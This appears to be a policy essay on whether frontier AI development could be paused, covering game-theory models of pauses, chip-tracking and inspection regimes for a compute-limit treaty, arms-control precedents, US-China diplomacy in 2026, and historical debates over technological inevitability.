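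A leader can stay ahead much longer if it slows down rather than stops. In this example, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally good models. Since research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.9% and never lose its lead, but with any smaller share it eventually would. Gan's 69-month common rule implies a share of less than 0.1%, so if a government imposed it only on its own companies, the follower would overtake them within 20 months.

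If both countries pause, neither falls behind, and the pause can last longer. In Gan's example, a joint one-year pause, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%. A one-year pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, but the leader can't safely pause for longer than a year. A joint two-year pause lowers the risk to 7%, provided that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If the other country carries on developing its own AI, the risk is 79%.

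The longer a pause lasts, the harder it is to police, because both countries keep installing chips. At Gan's assumed growth rate, each country has 16 times as much compute after two years and can do its own research four times as fast, though copying gets no faster. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would therefore catch the follower before it reached the frontier if it resumed work at the start, but not if it resumed a year later.

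Gan uses game theory to estimate how long two governments would keep to such an agreement. Each would do best by advancing secretly while the other waited, so monitoring has to deter cheating without costing more than the pause is worth. At the start, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a violation in time, because a country that is caught loses its head start. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. As the warning time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, and by month 18.9 adequate monitoring costs more than the governments will pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible.

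These dates depend on the values Gan assigns to survival and strategic control, and there is no evidence for those values. The trend is easier to believe than the dates. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040. On this reasoning, that pause would need either much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips, which would stop the warning time from shrinking.

### What a binding halt would require

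*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement based on a limit on training compute. Its parts depend on one another, since governments would struggle to enforce the limit without knowing where the chips are.

| Part of the agreement | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Training limit | Forbid training runs above a set amount of compute |
| Registered chips | Track new AI chips from the factory to an approved site |
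| Monitored data centers | Move all large groups of chips to sites where inspectors can check their use |
| Research limits | Restrict work that would make the training limit ineffective |
| Mutual inspection | Let other countries confirm all of this |

Companies could keep running their existing models, so customers would lose future improvements but not the services they already use. If monitoring proved unreliable, countries could switch chips off and let rivals confirm it, though this would be far more expensive.

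Controlling new chips would be the easiest part of an agreement to halt AI progress, because so few companies can make them. Finding the chips that countries already have is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous models came to need less compute. Large data centers are visible from space, but small ones look like any other building. The paper argues that the proposals pay too little attention to this search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Governments could find out more than Epoch AI, which works from public records.

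Limits on research would be even harder to check, because about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier count needed no more than eight chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check them, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and auditors who work inside AI companies. Several have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although none has ever done so.

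Small experiments don't always predict what will work in a large model, so researchers who wanted to push the frontier would still need a lot of compute, which is easier to detect than small experiments. Probably only tens of thousands of people could do the work, too. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. AI systems that can do this research would complicate enforcement. Inspectors can monitor them without invading anyone's privacy, but a country can copy an AI system far more easily than it can recruit a secret team of experts.

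Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which has similar concerns. Much of what the four have written is nevertheless about how a halt could fail.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett argues that governments which see no need for a halt today may still want the option later, and that they could lose it without noticing. Chips could spread to too many owners through smuggling or ordinary sales, and countries that expected a ban might secretly stockpile them.

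A fixed compute limit also gets weaker as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose the limit allows a thousandth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. Developers could train that model within the limit after 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or after about 20 months if it falls sixtyfold. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Restricting research would slow the fall in required compute, and Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would need such restrictions.

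An agreement made after developers had trained a dangerous model would be much harder to enforce. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Even an owner who kept a promise to delete the model could not prove that no copies remained. If the model could do AI research, anyone with a copy could keep improving AI methods without a large training run. Barnett considers this situation and continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government that refuses inspectors, by contrast, could change its position under a new leader or after a serious scare.

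Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could record who owns AI chips, keep chipmaking in a few places, pay for research on monitoring and require developers to report what their models can do. These steps would not slow AI by themselves. Monitoring may also not be ready in time, because some of the technology exists only as prototypes and Anthropic says AI is already doing a growing part of its research.

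### Nuclear tests, biological weapons and nuclear inspections

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally paused nuclear testing in November 1958, before they had a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared during the pause. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. Gan describes this problem, in which a rival gets a head start while the other side is still preparing to respond.

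In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests legal. More than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after it, nearly all of them underground, and both superpowers went on to develop warheads small enough to fit several on one missile.

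The Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced fallout, which was what many of its supporters wanted most, but it did little to slow weapons development. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it covered only large training runs because they are the easiest to detect. Developers would put more effort into small experiments and into improving existing models.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its program, which eventually involved tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik,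 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and without inspections it couldn't prove this to Soviet officials who doubted it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might have exposed military and commercial secrets. AI companies and armies would raise the same objection. Some AI research would be as easy to hide as biological research, though a country training a very large model in secret would still need to hide the power supply.

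Nuclear nonproliferation has been more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them in 2026. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty was not the only cause, since the United States also protected allies such as South Korea and Taiwan and pressed both to abandon secret weapons programs.

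Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons program from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider powers. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which shows that some governments will use force to stop a rival's program.

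AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that few countries can make them and a large program needs a lot of them. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three or more every year, and the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall that way. Uranium enriched for weapons also has few civilian uses, whereas millions of businesses use AI chips. And the Nonproliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons while asking other countries to do without, but an AI halt would have to restrain the leading countries themselves.

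The closest precedent for a verified agreement to halt AI development is the series of treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and the START treaty of 1991 added many kinds of inspection. Barnett cites START as evidence that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive checks. However, those inspectors were counting missiles, and both sides already had thousands of warheads, so missing one missile would hardly have changed the balance of power. Missing a hidden AI project might change it.

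### Diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI several times in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks focused on trade and AI in New York on September 20 (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In their statements, the two governments promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

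Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

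Trump and Xi's most concrete agreement was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't restrict what developers can train. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

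Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control.

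Those four subjects don't include a limit on training, and G20 declarations don't bind members. Britain has had some success with this kind of diplomacy, since the United States and China both signed the declaration on AI risks at its 2023 summit. But two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration. The compact could still make a later treaty easier if it got governments used to disclosing incidents and admitting independent evaluators.

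### Objections to a treaty

The Trump administration's main objection to a pause is that the United States is winning. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a pause would give up an advantage in return for a promise that is hard to check. Gan's example partly answers this objection, because a pause that both sides observed would preserve the lead. But that gives China a reason to refuse, since its leaders would be agreeing to stay seven or eight months behind, with far less compute, while the United States continued to restrict its chip supply.

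Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that countries seldom limit arms because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Inspecting AI data centers could pose a similar risk, since they may hold military plans, customers' records and the models themselves. Barnett suggests that satellite images and records of power use and chip sales could replace some visits to sensitive sites. These would help show where chips were, but not what they were doing.

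Enforcement also carries a risk of war. Barnett accepts that governments might in extreme cases have to use force against a country that broke the agreement. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centers is hard to believe, and it is more dangerous if someone believes it and is wrong about what the data centers contain. Economic penalties would be safer, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from AI might accept them.

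Dario Amodei's objection, that a halt would deny people great benefits, depends on how long the halt lasts and what it covers. If companies could keep running their current models, hospitals and software firms would lose less than under a general ban. Investors would lose far more, because they have priced AI companies' shares and lent money for data centers on the assumption that the models will keep improving. As more savings and jobs come to depend on that assumption, governments will find it harder to agree to a halt.

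## What the historical record can show about stopping AI

People who think nobody can stop AI often argue that no society has given up a technology this valuable for long. Their opponents list technologies that people slowed, abandoned or never built. Both sides have real cases, so the strength of their arguments depends largely on how they chose those cases and how closely the cases resemble frontier AI.

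### The argument that AI is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in the conclusion. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who studies compute limits.)

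*Progression of the Inevitable* argues that if one inventor gives up, another soon makes the same discovery, and it points to cases of independent invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminum. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The paper makes the same point about Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection.

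A country that refuses a technology with large and immediate economic or military benefits falls behind those that adopt it. Technologies also spread through copying, despite bans. Britain once forbade the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but according to Barnett and colleagues, the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

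They don't accept nuclear power and human cloning, the usual counterexamples. They argue that countries could do without nuclear power because coal and gas work about as well. Nuclear weapons are a better test in their view, and many countries built them. They also argue that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little.

The evidence from independent invention is weaker than it looks, because a list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) points out that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939 (Grace, *Let's think about slowing down AI*,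 2022), even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Independent invention shows that one company's restraint is unlikely to stop AI, but not that inventors can manage without an input they all need. Hall and Héroult both needed a lot of electricity. Barnett and colleagues themselves estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The shortage of chips had held back all developers, who moved quickly once they had enough.

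Encryption is also an imperfect precedent. The American government treated it as a military item until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but anyone with an ordinary computer could run it. A finished AI model is about as easy to copy as encryption software, but training the next one requires physical chips, which can't be sent over the internet.

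Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology, though not give it up entirely, so the dispute is largely about how long a delay can last. *On Inevitability* (2026) suggests attaching a number of years to every claim that a technology is inevitable, because almost anything is inevitable over a million years. According to AI Impacts, Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that ordinary regulation might pause AI research for about 50 years. Someone can therefore believe that AI is inevitable in the long run and still expect a delay of several decades.

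### Replies from history

Grace thinks people exaggerate economic forces by treating any pressure, however small, as irresistible. They dismiss as worthless any regulation that wouldn't stop every dangerous project and any delay that wouldn't last forever. Yet people often give up large benefits out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

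Grace also doubts that countries need a treaty to act alike. Many have separately decided against genetically altering people, even though doing so might make them more competitive. If several governments came to fear losing control of AI, they might separately regulate it in similar ways.

Grace uses a simple game to test whether rivals have to race. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever its rival does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that the technology destroys both countries' 10 units if either builds it. Now a country that builds alone can expect to lose 1 unit, so neither has a reason to start. But if one country builds, the other can expect to lose 6 units by joining in and 10 by holding back, so it does better to build too.

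With these payoffs, both countries should build if the risk of destruction is below 45%, neither should if it is above 90%, and each should copy the other if it is in between. Surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk of human extinction at only 5–10%, which is low enough for both to race. But Grace made up the payoffs, and extinction would be far worse than losing a contest. If a country considers destruction more than 17 times as bad as losing the 10 units, a 5% risk is enough to keep it from building first. Whether countries race therefore depends heavily on how great their leaders think the danger is, and the Trump administration doesn't appear to think it is this great.

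Maas takes a broader view of restraint and counts technologies that people dropped because of politics or misunderstandings. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that they started or considered. Maas concludes that people underestimate how often restraint has happened, but he doesn't claim that restraint on AI would be easy.

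Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues that a long stop in one industry is historically ordinary. American companies stopped starting new nuclear reactors soon after 1978, and the rest of the economy kept growing, though someone told of the stop in advance might have expected a war or a dictatorship. Heninger therefore rejects the idea that only a global police state could stop AI for long. Most of his evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, and he admits that history is a much weaker guide to a pause of 1,000 years.

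Heninger also argues that governments can prevent innovation more easily than they can prevent copying. Most advances in an industry come from one or a few cities. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, its people and money seldom regroup elsewhere. A country that violates international norms also tends to attract little innovation. He expects a long pause to slow even the search for better algorithms, because talent and capital would move to other industries.

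Heninger's argument is a good reason to think that stopping the American leaders would do more than hand their work to someone else. But China already has a second cluster, with its own engineers and chip industry, that is only seven or eight months behind, so it wouldn't have to re-form one. The argument applies much better if both countries stop.

Others have rejected inevitability. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies to Mechanize that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. According to its subtitle, journalist Garrison Lovely's forthcoming book *Obsolete* will explain how to stop the AI industry's race. A Hoover Institution article contrasts Lovely with Amodei and calls the choice between them misleading, because AI is already in wide use and people will decide what to do with it. However, deciding how to use existing models is different from deciding whether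 to train stronger ones.

### Comparative studies

In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compare 12 moratoriums, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, to learn what a moratorium on geoengineering could achieve. They sort the cases by purpose.

A *risk-management* moratorium gives people time to study a danger and write rules. The pauses in recombinant DNA and dangerous virus research are the clearest examples. A *principled-conflict* moratorium is a partial victory for people who consider an activity wrong however safe it becomes. Only the American halt to funding for fetal research fully fits this type. A *bargaining* moratorium keeps negotiators from spoiling a deal, for example by seizing territory while they discuss who owns it. Four cases fit, including the pauses in nuclear testing and in Antarctic territorial claims.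 The other five, including whaling, cloning and European GM crops, had mixed purposes.

Scientists led both of the clear risk-management moratoriums, with quite different results. In 2011 researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers paused this work for 60 days, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Their stated aims included explaining the benefits of the research. In early 2013 they resumed work in countries that had approved guidelines, before anyone had finished the risk assessment NIH had called for.

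Critics thought the researchers had used the time to justify themselves. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for such experiments from October 2014 to December 2017, but the suspension affected only about two dozen experiments. Herzog and Parson think the recombinant DNA moratorium worked better because it produced strict rules that scientists could relax later.

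AI companies that pause voluntarily and decide for themselves when to resume could provoke the same distrust as the influenza researchers did. The companies and their critics may also want different kinds of moratorium. Amodei wants time to reduce a risk, while some opponents of superintelligence don't want companies to build it at all. Herzog and Parson expect that people who carry out an activity will never support a principled-conflict moratorium on it. AI companies would therefore probably accept a 90-day wait much more readily than a ban with no conditions for ending it.

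The cloning case also shows how hard it is to set a rule's scope. A broad rule blocks useful research, but a narrow one loses its effect as scientists develop methods it doesn't mention. A limit on training compute also loses its effect, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

To learn when concern about harm to other people can overcome a large incentive, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examined three technologies in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In AI Impacts' reading, social norms strongly influenced all three, especially where regulators enforced them. Because it is unclear who could have captured the benefits to society, the actual incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. American companies spend $840 billion a year on data centers, which suggests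 that the incentive in AI is much greater.

Harrison, who estimated the influence of protest on geoengineering and GM crops, did the same for other cases. He thinks that protest raised the chances of several outcomes by:

- 40–70 percentage points for particular British climate policies in 2019
- 20–40 points for President Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, and 5–15 for the arms treaties that followed
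- 10–30 points for Germany's exit from nuclear power
- 5–25 points for national bans on CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases in spray cans and refrigerators, and 1–10 for the stricter international rules of 1990

These are rough guesses too. Harrison also looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, which leaves out movements that achieved nothing. In the cases listed, protest has more influence on national decisions than on the treaties that followed them. If that is right, protesters have a better chance of getting one government to restrain its AI companies than of achieving a worldwide halt.

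### What lists of cases can prove

One clear case of restraint disproves the claim that people never give up valuable technologies. Showing how often attempts to stop a technology succeed would require a list of all serious attempts, including the failures, and nobody has one. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. Even if all 160 were genuine, the success rate would be 50% if people had tried to stop 320 technologies and 5% if they had tried to stop 3,200.

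The available lists of cases are biased in both directions. People remember the weapons that governments built but forget those that were only proposed, such as Edward Teller's bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. This makes restraint look rarer than it was. But AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then chose promising ones, so its three successes can't show how often restraint succeeds. Mechanize's founders picked bans that failed, so their examples can't show this either.

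Some supposed cases of restraint also look weaker on inspection. Maas mentions Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but the military released the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. Maas also mentions a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the government restricted guns without banning them, and villagers kept many to protect their crops. Maas accepts that people often dropped a technology because it seemed too expensive or unworkable, and finds only a few cases in which treaties, public opinion or concern about risks appears to have been decisive.

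Starting from measurements of technical performance is one way to avoid relying on hand-picked cases. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 data series and finds 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of which lasted decades. Long stops therefore seem common. But the researchers identified the plateaus by eye, and a plateau can't show whether people chose to stop or engineers ran out of ideas.

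Many restraints also applied only to some countries or some uses, such as Europe's limits on GM crops and America's limits on stem cell funding. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists drugs, housing and even hairdressing among the things that American governments regulate strictly. Those examples show that governments can regulate almost anything, but drug companies still develop new drugs every year.

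### How frontier AI compares

The table compares frontier AI with the main past cases. Most entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Private profit | Number of actors | Visibility | Military value | Substitutes | Stage when the brake was applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Moderate | Dozens of utilities | High | Low | Coal, gas | In commercial use |
| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | A few manufacturers | High | Low | Slower jets | Prototypes |
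| Recombinant DNA | Little yet | Dozens of laboratories | Low | Possible | Few | First experiments |
| Solar geoengineering | Low | A few teams | High outdoors | Low | Cutting emissions | Before large field tests |
| GM crops in Europe | High | A few seed companies | High | None | Ordinary crops | On sale |
| Human cloning | Low | A few possible clinics | Low | Low for decades | Fertility treatment | Before any known birth |
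| CFCs | High | A few large producers | High at factories | Low | Newer chemicals | Mature |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Dozens of capable states | Moderate | Very high | None as powerful | After wartime use |
| Biological weapons | None | Several states | Low | Uncertain | Other weapons | State programs |
| Frontier AI | High revenue, uneven profit | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for big data centers, low for small experiments | High | Existing models, human workers | In wide use, improving fast |

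Strong limits on AI are easier to enforce because there are few developers and their data centers are visible. *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and asks how something so centralized can be inevitable. That count leaves out Google, but even a longer list would be short enough for one government to supervise. Advanced chips also come from a complicated and concentrated industry, which makes them much easier to track than bacteria. This advantage could shrink if developers learn to spread training across many small sites, so Barnett's *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research on the technique.

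AI's profitability and the lack of good substitutes suggest that constraints would slow it only weakly. CFCs are the most encouraging precedent, because governments agreed to phase out a profitable product almost everywhere. But by the mid-1980s the largest producer, DuPont, had realized that it could make more money from replacements. Harrison also cites estimates that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, even if no other country took part. AI companies have no replacement product that they expect to make them more money than better models would. They could keep selling their current models during a halt, but competition would lower the price.

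AI's military value makes it harder to restrain internationally. Of the cases in the table, only nuclear weapons are similarly attractive to governments. South Africa, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus gave up the ones they had built or inherited, but the leading nuclear powers kept theirs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews an argument that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead. A halt that left China permanently behind would face this objection, though a treaty could offer China something in return.

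The stage of development may be the greatest disadvantage for efforts to stop AI. Maas finds that countries have more often held back on their own when a technology needed many years of work and had no profitable uses along the way, whereas AI models earn money at each step. Harrison suggests that protesters might have had the most influence in the 2010s, when universities did more of the leading research. In 2022, Maas also thought that public aversion to AI was weak or absent, but it is now widespread in the United States.

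The table includes no technology that offered high private profit and high military value, lacked good substitutes, and was still stopped worldwide for a long time. This is only moderate evidence against a long worldwide stop for AI, because nine cases are far too few to show which of the six features matters most, and none of the nine technologies depended on a single input as concentrated as advanced chips.
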